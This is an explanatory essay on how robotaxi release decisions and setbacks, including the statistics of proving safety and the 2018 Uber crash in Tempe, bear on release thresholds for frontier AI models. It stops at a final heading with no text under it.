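# What robotaxi deployment decisions and setbacks teach about frontier AI release thresholds

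## What is a release threshold, and why compare robotaxis with AI models?

A release threshold is the set of conditions that a system must meet before its developer puts it into wider use. Most makers of dangerous or complicated things have one in some form, but it is unusually hard to set for robotaxis (self-driving taxis) and the most capable AI models. In both fields, a company must decide when to let a system it has kept under close watch serve the public. Its readiness criteria are the tests, targets and reviews it uses to judge whether the system has reached the threshold. A system that meets all of these criteria may still not be ready, because the company may have chosen the wrong ones.

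For a robotaxi, the clearest such date is the day it stops carrying a safety driver, a person in the driver's seat who must take over when the system errs. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened rides without one to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, on 8 October 2020. According to Waymo (2020), a blind man named Steve Mahan rode alone through Austin in 2015, in a small car with a top speed of 25 miles an hour, and a programme for early riders began around Phoenix in 2017. Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020) reports that in the summer of 2019 the company began carrying a few hundred selected customers without safety drivers, under non-disclosure agreements. Driverless trips made up 5 to 10% of Waymo's rides in 2020 before the company opened them to everyone. This approach is called a staged release, in which the developer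 widens access in steps, with a check before each one.

The equivalent event for an AI model is its release to the public. OpenAI released GPT-2, a text-writing model it announced in February 2019, in stages. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive text, so it published only the smallest version at first. It released larger versions in May and August while it watched for misuse, and the full model in November. OpenAI could not take GPT-2 back because anyone could download it. Developers of the strongest models now mostly keep them on their own computers and sell access, so release happens when they open a website or programming interface to customers.

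A threshold can also be too strict. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Any such claim depends on a human benchmark, which is the crash rate or behaviour of human drivers used for comparison, and the choice of benchmark is debatable. But if the figure is even roughly right, a company that waits for a better car lets people be hurt in the meantime.

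### Terms from the car industry

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, a paper by Waymo's safety staff (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), uses the standard definition of that task from the engineering body SAE. The task includes steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. Waymo's system is at SAE's Level 4, which means that within its operating limits it must also handle its own failures, with no human standing by to take over.

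Those limits are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developer intends the system to work. A company releases a driving system only for a certain domain, and it can shrink that domain when something goes wrong. Waymo did so in November 2026, after its cars had driven into closed freeway lanes. It filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways while engineers worked on a repair.

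Driverless operation means driving on public roads with no company employee in the car. SAE's definition is looser, requiring only that nobody on board be a driver or be ready to take over. That leaves room for dispute about whether a car is driverless if it carries a safety monitor, a company employee who supervises the ride and can stop the vehicle. Tesla began its robotaxi service with such monitors, so the stricter definition is safer to use. Driverless cars still have human support. Waymo's remote staff can give the system information and directions, but Favarò and colleagues insist that they do not drive, because the software still performs the whole driving task.

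Then there is the word "safe". The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and Favarò and colleagues set out the chain of definitions underneath it:

- Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.
- Residual risk is what remains after all the safeguards are in place.
- Residual risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards.
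- An acceptance criterion is a concrete test for the absence of unreasonable risk, and a validation target is the value a company must reach to argue that it has met the criterion.

Suppose a company's criterion is that its cars injure people no more often than human drivers do on the same streets. Its validation target might then be some number of injury crashes per million miles. The upper part of the chain is based on what society accepts, and Favarò and colleagues call for public consensus on acceptable risk. The company sets the numbers in the lower part itself, and no step in the chain guarantees that they match what society accepts.

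A developer brings all this together in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, adds that the argument must hold "for a given application in a given environment", so a safety case for daytime city streets does not cover freeways. Other industries used safety cases first, often after a disaster. A known weakness is that the people who write the case usually want the system approved, and may decide that it is safe before they gather the favourable evidence. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this worry and say that publishing Waymo's method is part of the answer. Publication helps somewhat, but they describe their paper as a methods paper, not a results paper, so an outsider who knows how Waymo builds its argument still cannot check whether the argument succeeds.

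### Terms from AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, so the term refers to different models each year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, but newer models have since overtaken all three.

Developers of these models worry less about ordinary accidents than about rare, very large harms, such as a terrorist obtaining a biological weapon with a model's help or an attack on a power grid. Koessler and colleagues, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguish two ways of setting thresholds for such harms.

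A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. The developer tests, for instance, whether the model can guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen, and if it can, the safeguards must be in place before release. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer or regulator will accept. The paper's example is a cap on how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

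A model's risk can change a great deal while its abilities stay the same, depending on whether ten vetted researchers or ten million strangers use it. Risk also depends on the filters around the model, how many people want to do harm, and what other obstacles they face. A risk threshold therefore addresses what people care about, and other industries set numerical ones. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand per plant as unacceptable, and below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

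Nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model nearly that precisely. Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates highly unreliable, so they propose a compromise. A company should first decide how much risk it would accept, then work out which abilities would push the risk past that limit and which safeguards would bring it back, and then make release decisions mainly by testing for those abilities. A company that skips the first step has not tried to measure how close its capability thresholds are to real danger. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies had increasingly adopted capability thresholds but did not appear to have clear limits on risk.

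In these terms, the car industry's "absence of unreasonable risk" is a risk threshold, but it has no numerical value until a company sets an acceptance criterion.

### The four companies and the agencies that oversee them

The robotaxi evidence comes from four companies: Waymo; Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), the ride-hailing company's self-driving arm; Cruise, a San Francisco firm in which General Motors (GM) held a majority stake; and Tesla, the electric-car maker run by Elon Musk.

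| Company | First public-road tests | First driverless rides | Main setback | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber ATG | 2016, Pittsburgh | None | March 2018: a test car with a safety driver killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona | Defunct; Uber agreed in December 2020 to sell it to Aurora, now a developer of self-driving trucks |
| Cruise | 2015, San Francisco | November 2021 for staff; February 2022 for the public | October 2023: a car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended its driverless permits | Defunct as a robotaxi service; GM stopped funding it in December 2024 |
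| Waymo | 2009, California | 2015, a single rider; 2019, selected customers; October 2020, the public | November 2026: California barred its driverless cars from freeways | Driverless rides in 15 US metropolitan areas, on surface streets only |
| Tesla | 2016, California | January 2026, Austin | From July 2025: crashes in Austin with safety monitors aboard | Driverless rides in eight cities in Texas and Florida; supervised rides in the San Francisco Bay Area |

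Two of the four no longer exist as robotaxi businesses, and each declined after a single nighttime crash. The other two differ in age and size. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Tesla put its purpose-built Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin only that month.

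Four public bodies come up again and again in these cases:

- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and oversees recalls.
- The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes, but cannot order them.
- The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that companies need to test and deploy driverless cars on the state's roads.
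- The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) issues the permits that companies need to carry passengers in them, and collects data on the rides.

Regulators have quite different powers before and after a launch, and a company may face several regulators at once. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November 2026. Two days later, the California DMV changed Waymo's deployment permit to keep the company off freeways.

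### Why compare them

Robotaxis are worth comparing with general-purpose AI models because the decisions to release them have a similar structure. The products themselves are very different, which limits how far each lesson applies.

Both concern learned systems. Engineers train these systems on large amounts of data instead of writing a rule for every situation, then test them to find out what they do. No one can list all their failures beforehand. On 6 November 2026, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. A test plan might easily miss that situation. Waymo's failures with closed construction lanes are in a way more troubling, because the company knew about the problem. As Potter recounted, Waymo had paused freeway rides over it in May and filed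 a recall report in June. It resumed the rides later in the year, and its cars drove into closed lanes again. The developer of a learned system may know of a failure, work on it, and wrongly believe it is fixed. Frontier models pose the same difficulty over a far wider range of uses, many of which customers invent after the release.

In both fields, the company also largely judges its own readiness. Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020), published three weeks after the Phoenix opening, stated that there was no universally accepted way to evaluate the safety of autonomous vehicles. Waymo had therefore written its own performance criteria, and an internal Safety Board approved new activities. In 2021 it proposed that federal regulation should start with self-certification, in which a manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules without needing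 prior government approval. Frontier AI companies make what Koessler and colleagues call go/no-go decisions, and in doing so accept some level of risk on the public's behalf, whether or not they state how much. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to set that level.

The company that judges whether its system is ready also gains from releasing it early. The first company to run robotaxis in a city wins riders and learns from them, and the first to release a model with a new ability wins customers in much the same way. Companies also go where they can expand fastest. Kothari, in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, attributed Tesla's concentration in Texas and Florida to fewer regulatory roadblocks there, which let it add cars and widen its service areas sooner. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless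 vehicle goes on sale* that by mid-November 2026 Tesla was already offering the Cybercab to selected buyers at $29,990.

The companies' judgements may still be right, but this is a good reason to set a threshold before the results come in. A company that measures the risk before deciding how much is acceptable will be tempted to accept whatever it has measured. Koessler and colleagues list protection against this kind of motivated reasoning as a benefit of risk thresholds. They also point out that a company bound by a fixed limit may have an incentive to produce low estimates instead.

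## How many miles does it take to show that a robotaxi is safe?

A company that promises its cars will kill fewer people than human drivers do can hardly test that promise before launch. Human drivers cause many deaths in total but very few per mile. In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a small test fleet could run for years without killing anyone and still provide little evidence that it is safer than human drivers.

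### A record with no deaths

Suppose a fleet has the same small chance F of causing a death in every mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ, which for very small F is almost exactly e^(−nF). A clean record doesn't prove that F is zero, but it would be unlikely if F were large. Statisticians usually reject any value of F that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value satisfies e^(−nF) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives nF ≈ 3, so after n miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on F is about 3/n, or three deaths per n miles.

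*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, calculates that a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to drive that far. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra adds that 10,000 cars would take only six weeks. That is little help to a company that wants to know whether its cars are safe before it puts 10,000 of them on the road. Waymo, the largest operator, reached 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). By then its service had been open to the public for more than five years.

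The result also depends heavily on luck. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, with only a 22% chance of none. One death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles, even though it would not show that the cars were dangerous.

The 3/n rule only gives a ceiling. To estimate the actual rate, a company has to observe failures, and the precision depends on how many it observes. With x events, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a margin of 20% takes 96 events. At the human death rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock worked out the same sums for less serious events:

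| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than this, after no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate to within 20%, if it matches this | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| It is 20% better than this (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

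A large test programme can therefore drive enough miles to measure rates of crashes and injuries, but not deaths. Measurement also gets harder as the cars improve, because safer cars have fewer failures to count.

### A handful of crashes

A new robotaxi service will have a few crashes, and someone will divide them by the mileage and announce a rate. For example, a hypothetical fleet might have 4 injury crashes in 5 million miles, or 0.8 per million, in a city where human drivers have 1.5 per million. The company could truthfully advertise an injury crash rate 47% lower than that of the city's human drivers.

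The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare and independent events, gives the range of true rates that fit those 4 crashes. The range runs from 1.1 expected crashes, at which 4 or more would happen only 2.5% of the time, to 10.2, at which 4 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 5 million miles gives a 95% interval of 0.22 to 2.05 crashes per million miles, which includes the human rate of 1.5. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the city's human drivers would have 4 or fewer crashes over that distance about 13% of the time.

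If the fleet had driven ten times as far at the same rate, with 40 crashes in 50 million miles, the interval would run from 0.57 to 1.09 crashes per million miles and the claim would hold up. The shortcut formula of plus or minus 1.96√x works tolerably for 40 crashes but badly for 4, and Kalra and Paddock advise using an exact interval for fewer than 30 crashes. Too few miles can also limit real comparisons. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, compared Waymo with human drivers in four cities, it had only about 555,000 miles to examine in Austin, *Collision Repair Mag* reported, far too few to reach a conclusion about that city.

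### Which human drivers?

The interval accounts for chance but not for a badly chosen human benchmark. Many small crashes are never reported to the police. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers, but 382 once they include an estimate of the unreported ones. A robotaxi company has sensors on every car and can log everything. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) even describes a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary vehicle. A fleet with 300 crashes of all sizes per 100 million miles would have 58% more crashes than human drivers by the first figure and 21% fewer by the second.

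The other remedy is to discard the robotaxi crashes that no human would have reported. This removes most of them, since IIHS researchers judged that only 22% of 736 crashes with the automation engaged were likely to be police-reportable, according to Carrier Management (2026). That judgement depends on accounts the companies write. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a written test of reportability to such accounts. Of the 512 crashes in which the company named a police agency elsewhere on the form, the model marked 240 as not reportable, nearly always because the written account did not mention the police.

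Measures of crash severity can be biased for or against robotaxis. Counting tows makes robotaxi crashes look worse than they are, because fleet operators tow a robotaxi whenever it cannot resume driving itself, however light the damage. Counting injuries makes them look milder, because an empty robotaxi has no passenger to hurt. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes involved a robotaxi with no passenger. Among crashes serious enough to compare, 28% of those involving robotaxis injured someone, against 66% of those involving human drivers. The robotaxi figure rose to 44% when a passenger was aboard, so a good part of the difference comes from empty cars.

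A fleet can also lower its crash rate by driving more on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* examined one manufacturer's claim that its cars with a higher level of automation crashed 43% less than its others. Adjusting for freeway driving reduced the difference to 10%. Comparing a fleet with other drivers in the same county, the common practice, may not be enough. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues note in *Dynamic Benchmarks* that a ride-hailing fleet may drive in different places and at different hours than those drivers.

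The hardest part is deciding which human drivers to compare robotaxis with. The average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or texting. In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Kalra (2017) told Congress that alcohol was a factor in 29% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. The 2015 death rate was 1.12 per 100 million miles. Without the alcohol-related crashes, it would be about 0.80, assuming that drunk drivers cover few of the miles. A fleet with a rate of 0.9 would be 20% safer than the average driver but 13% more dangerous than the average sober driver. The sober-driver benchmark is itself uncertain, because Kalra and Paddock had put alcohol's share at 41% a year earlier.

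It is not obvious which human drivers a robotaxi should be compared with. If robotaxis replace typical trips, the average driver is the fair benchmark for their effect on a city's death toll. But a passenger who would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober professional driver has reason to want a stricter benchmark. Cruise tried to address this by building its benchmark from 5.6 million miles of recorded human ride-hail driving. A robotaxi with a large enough safety advantage would beat most of these benchmarks, but whether a modest claim such as "10% safer than a human" is true depends on which drivers are used for comparison.

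### When the software changes

All of these calculations assume that the system being measured stays the same, but robotaxi software changes over time. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles without a death, using ten successive versions of its software for 10 million miles each. The pooled record gives an upper limit of 3 deaths per 100 million miles for the average of the ten versions. The current version's 10 million miles, taken alone, give an upper limit of 30 deaths per 100 million miles.

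Ignoring the earlier miles after a software update would be too strict, because most of the system usually carries over and the engineers may have changed only how it behaves at one kind of junction. But mileage alone doesn't show how much of the old evidence still counts. Judging that requires an argument about what changed and what the change could affect, which is difficult to make for a learned system because retraining to correct one behaviour can alter others. Kalra and Paddock expected that statistically verifying an improvement would take many millions of new miles, which a company that updates its cars every few weeks will never accumulate between updates. Expanding the operational design domain creates the same gap in the evidence even if the software stays fixed.

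The human benchmark changes too, though more slowly. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars got better. A robotaxi with a death rate below the 1994 figure might therefore have been more dangerous than human drivers in 2013.

### Simulation and near misses

Simulation helps most with the update problem, because a company can run old and new software through the same situations overnight. It can also estimate a crash rate if the simulated traffic behaves realistically. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, an openly available driving system, in about 6,000 episodes and measured 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate.

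That was easy to measure, because a system that crashes every few hundred miles quickly produces plenty of data. The test also gave the software a perfect description of the traffic lights and objects around it, so the result covers only planning and could not have revealed a failure to notice a pedestrian. For a system close to the human crash rate, the result would depend on rare behaviour by simulated people, which is the hardest part of the simulation to check against real behaviour.

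Another approach is to run the software in "shadow mode", where it makes decisions while a human drives, and engineers compare its decisions with the human's. A carmaker with many customers can collect miles this way very fast and without putting anyone at extra risk. Kalra thought the approach was promising but unvalidated. Because other drivers react to the human, engineers can't learn how they would have responded to the software's choices.

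Near misses are much more common than deaths. If a fleet brakes hard to avoid a collision once every thousand miles, it will do so about a thousand times in a million miles, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 6%. A sudden rise after an update is a good reason to stop the rollout. But estimating deaths from near misses requires a stable ratio between the two, and the ratio for human drivers may not hold for software. A car that brakes early for every pedestrian it detects will have few near misses, and it may not log one when it fails to detect a pedestrian. Near misses and simulation results are better evidence that a release is not ready than that it is ready.

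### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued in RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017) against waiting until self-driving cars seem nearly perfect, which a company might do if nobody can prove safety before launch. They modelled road deaths under a policy that allows the cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver, and under policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. The 10% policy saved more lives in the short term in most of the 500 possible futures they examined, and in the long term in all of them, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

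In one scenario, for example, cars that are 10% safer arrive in 2020, become 90% safer by 2035 as they learn from the road, and have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the total is 580,000. The result depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve through wide use. The early cars are nearly perfect five years before the late ones go on sale, so waiting has no benefit. If improvement came mainly from simulation and small test fleets, waiting would lead to fewer additional deaths.

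A more serious difficulty comes from Kalra's own earlier work. The model takes it as given that the cars are 10% safer on the day they arrive. By the formula in *Driving to Safety*, confirming a 10% advantage in deaths would take about 51 billion miles. A regulator who adopted the permissive policy would have no way of knowing that the cars qualified, and might admit cars that were 10% worse. RAND acknowledged that no accepted method existed for telling when a car had reached a given level. Kalra also conceded that a backlash after a single crash could halt the industry, and thought the right answer lay "somewhere in between" the two policies. (Her spouse was then president of Nuro, a self-driving company. RAND stated that neither he nor his employers had any influence on the work.)

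### Safe enough for whom?

People in the industry disagree about whether such totals are enough to show that a robotaxi is safe. Between 2019 and 2021, social scientists interviewed 50 developers, researchers and policymakers in Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States. Some judged safety by performance and expected good enough statistics to persuade the public and regulators. Others, often with experience of older safety-critical machines, wanted to know why a system behaves as it does and what happens when it fails. One safety engineer proposed assuming that the car will kill someone and then looking for how that could happen. Another interviewee accepted the argument from averages but admitted that it is hard to make to a parent whose child the car has run over.

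An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Suppose a city has 100 road deaths a year, 60 of people in cars and 40 of pedestrians, and robotaxis change these numbers to 30 and 50. Total deaths fall by a fifth while pedestrian deaths rise by a quarter. This would count as a success under Kalra and Groves's model, but pedestrians, who get none of the convenience, might disagree.

People who share the road with robotaxis did not agree to take part in a test. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025) contrasts a surgeon's plea for rapid expansion with a complaint from someone who co-wrote a forthcoming book that deaths on this scale would have halted a drug trial. The complaint is weak if taken literally, because patients die in many drug trials, and what matters is whether more die with the drug than without it. Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either. But a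 drug trial has volunteers who know they are taking part, a comparison group, and usually a monitoring board outside the company that can stop it. A person crossing the street in a robotaxi's test area has none of these protections unless a public authority provides them. This lack of consent is a reason not to let a company set the acceptable risk alone, and to start with few cars on limited roads, with someone outside the company able to stop them. It is not a reason to wait for perfection, since waiting also exposes people to a risk they did not choose.

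## Why did Uber's test car kill a pedestrian?

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 belonging to Uber ATG hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. She was probably the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving vehicle. The car was driving itself, and the only person in it was its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. Most of what follows comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019, HAR-19/03), which draws on the car's logs and cabin video.

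### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Path it predicted for her | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects her about 350 feet ahead. The car is doing 44 mph, and Vasquez has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Lidar, a laser scanner, detects her |
| 4.2 to 3.9 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the lane to the car's left | The road straightens, bringing her into an attentive driver's view |
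| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | The software plans to slow for a right turn on its route |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | It is too late to steer around her. The software begins a one-second wait |
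| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The wait ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | | | Vasquez, who looked up about a second before impact, turns the wheel. The car is doing 39 mph |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of that kind of object. For instance, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along the lane. But whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the earlier positions and started again from a single position, which doesn't show which way the object is moving. The sensors tracked Herzberg until the crash, but the software repeatedly discarded the positions that showed she was walking from left to right into the car's path.

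Even if the software had classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only by continuously tracking someone it had already classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Yet Uber had trained its safety drivers for people crossing away from crosswalks, using motorised dummies. The drivers routinely met such pedestrians, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

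The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily, so in an emergency the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, and Uber relied on the safety driver to take over. The software didn't warn her that it was delaying. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* stated that the car alerted her when the delay began, but the logs in the NTSB report show the alert came a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact.

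After the wait, the software braked as hard as Uber allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded the alert and slowed the car gradually rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

The one-second wait has perhaps had too much attention. Uber limited how quickly braking force could increase, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum force it allowed, which was more time than remained. Braking immediately within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed somewhat but would not have prevented the crash. The software missed its real chance to prevent it in the four seconds before the wait.

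Vasquez also had a chance to prevent the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time. The street lights were adequate, and the scene was considerably brighter than it looks in the dashcam video.

### How did Uber judge that it was ready?

Uber ATG allowed the car to drive itself at any hour, but only on mapped routes other than highways, at no more than 45 mph, and not in heavy rain or snow. These limits amount to an operational design domain. They don't specify how well the software must drive before it is allowed to operate within them.

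The NTSB found that the company had no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to assessing the risks of road testing. The head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, also had that duty. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber ATG did have a technical team for system safety, but it relied on Uber's corporate values for general safety guidance, and these included "We make bold bets." After the crash, an internal audit recommended that Uber consistently require software to pass track and offline tests before any road test, and that it write guidelines on how, when and where to use public roads. Uber probably was not already doing these things.

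The New York Times reported within days of the crash that Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per intervention by a safety driver in Arizona. It also reported that the company wanted to offer a driverless service by the end of the year, and that local managers hoped to give the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a glitch-free ride in April. The NTSB did not attribute the crash to these targets or deadlines. It did record a commercial motive for putting one person in each car instead of two, which Uber said let it run more cars.

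Miles per intervention is a poor criterion for readiness. A company can raise the figure by improving the software, or by letting it keep driving in situations where a cautious developer would have a human take over. The NTSB noted a similar criticism of California's requirement that companies report how often their systems disengage.

According to the NTSB's timeline, the car failed mainly at classifying the pedestrian and predicting her path. That doesn't quite match another press report, from May 2018, in which the technology news site The Information said badly tuned hazard software may have contributed to the crash, as Gizmodo later recounted. But the wish to avoid false alarms did shape the car's emergency braking.

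### The protections Uber removed or neglected

| Protection | What Uber did | Reason given | Evidence that it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking | Switched them off whenever its own system was driving | The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank competing commands | In Volvo's simulations the standard car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three |
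| A second employee in the passenger seat | Withdrew this person in September and October 2017 | A new tablet made note-taking simple enough for one person, and Uber could run more cars | The remaining driver had more to do, and no colleague to spot a hazard or a phone |
| Video of the safety driver | Seldom reviewed it, usually only after someone reported a violation | None; Uber described the reviews as random spot-checks but could not document how often it made them | Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rules in under a year, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video |

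Volvo's simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing body, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber's two technical objections described real problems, but it solved both within nine months of the crash by changing its radars' frequency and working out with Volvo which system should have priority.

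Each of these decisions is defensible on its own. An engineer could reasonably worry about two systems sending conflicting brake commands, and a second person who mostly typed notes on a laptop may have seemed an unnecessary expense. But every decision left more to the same safety driver, who had to make up for what the software missed and for the absence of both the Volvo system and a colleague. The company rarely checked whether she was watching the road. Uber ATG also had no dedicated safety manager, so nobody there had the sole job of working out the changes' combined effect.

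### Automation complacency

People who supervise an automated system tend to pay less attention to it when it seldom fails. Researchers call this automation complacency and have found it in air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial plants. As a driving system improves, its human supervisor therefore becomes more likely to miss the failures that remain.

Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. On the night of the crash, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. On her first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the section of Mill Avenue where the crash later happened. At 45 mph, a car covers a third of a mile in that time. Nothing went wrong, and she drove the loop again. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

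The NTSB called the safety driver's distraction a typical effect of complacency, which seems only partly right. Her account had begun streaming a television show at 9:16, a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so she can't simply have started watching out of boredom after half an hour of driving. Uber's cars also weren't especially reliable. Smart Cities Dive reported a manager's estimate that safety drivers had to take over every one to three miles. On this trip, however, the car had driven itself for 19 minutes since her last takeover, which may be long enough for a person to stop expecting trouble, even in an unreliable car.

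Some safety drivers will stop watching the road, through boredom or misconduct, and a company that relies on them needs a way to notice within seconds. Uber had a camera that could be used for this but was not using it in real time.

### Robbie Miller's warning

The manager was Robbie Miller, who worked in Uber ATG's testing operations and had worked on Google's self-driving project, now Waymo. On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, he sent an 890-word email to Eric Meyhofer, who headed the unit, and to its vice-president of software and five other executives and lawyers. The Information published the email that December.

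Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the safety driver's behaviour or the technology. Cars were damaged nearly every other day in February. One had driven along a pavement for several metres, and Miller said that colleagues had essentially ignored this until he raised it. He added that he would not have been surprised if Waymo had grounded its whole fleet for weeks after such an incident. MyJoyOnline reported that in another case a collision was avoided only because a neighbouring driver swerved, and that logs of such incidents could wait days or weeks for a senior manager to read them.

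He proposed cutting the fleet by up to 85%, stopping tests after every accident and reviewing even minor incidents immediately. He also wanted a second person back in each car, as Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reported.

The executives reportedly never replied. Miller's superior told him the team would look into it, and one source said Uber's review after the crash covered some of his points. Miller left for another job soon after sending the email. He later worked at a self-driving truck company, so he was not a disinterested critic by the time the story appeared, but Gizmodo reported that The Information had checked his claims with 15 former and five current employees.

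Miller described a fleet in much worse shape than Uber's crash records suggest. The records show 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting Herzberg's death, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's. Both accounts could be accurate, because Miller seems to have counted any damage, including damage caused by the safety drivers, while the NTSB's count of 37 covers only cars that were driving themselves. Anyone who saw only the NTSB's count could have concluded that other people's driving was the main problem.

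A careful company might have needed more than five days to answer an email with such drastic proposals. The earlier incidents are more damaging to Uber's case. If Miller's account is right, managers already had records of a car on the pavement and a near miss, but kept the fleet running without promptly examining either.

### Who was to blame?

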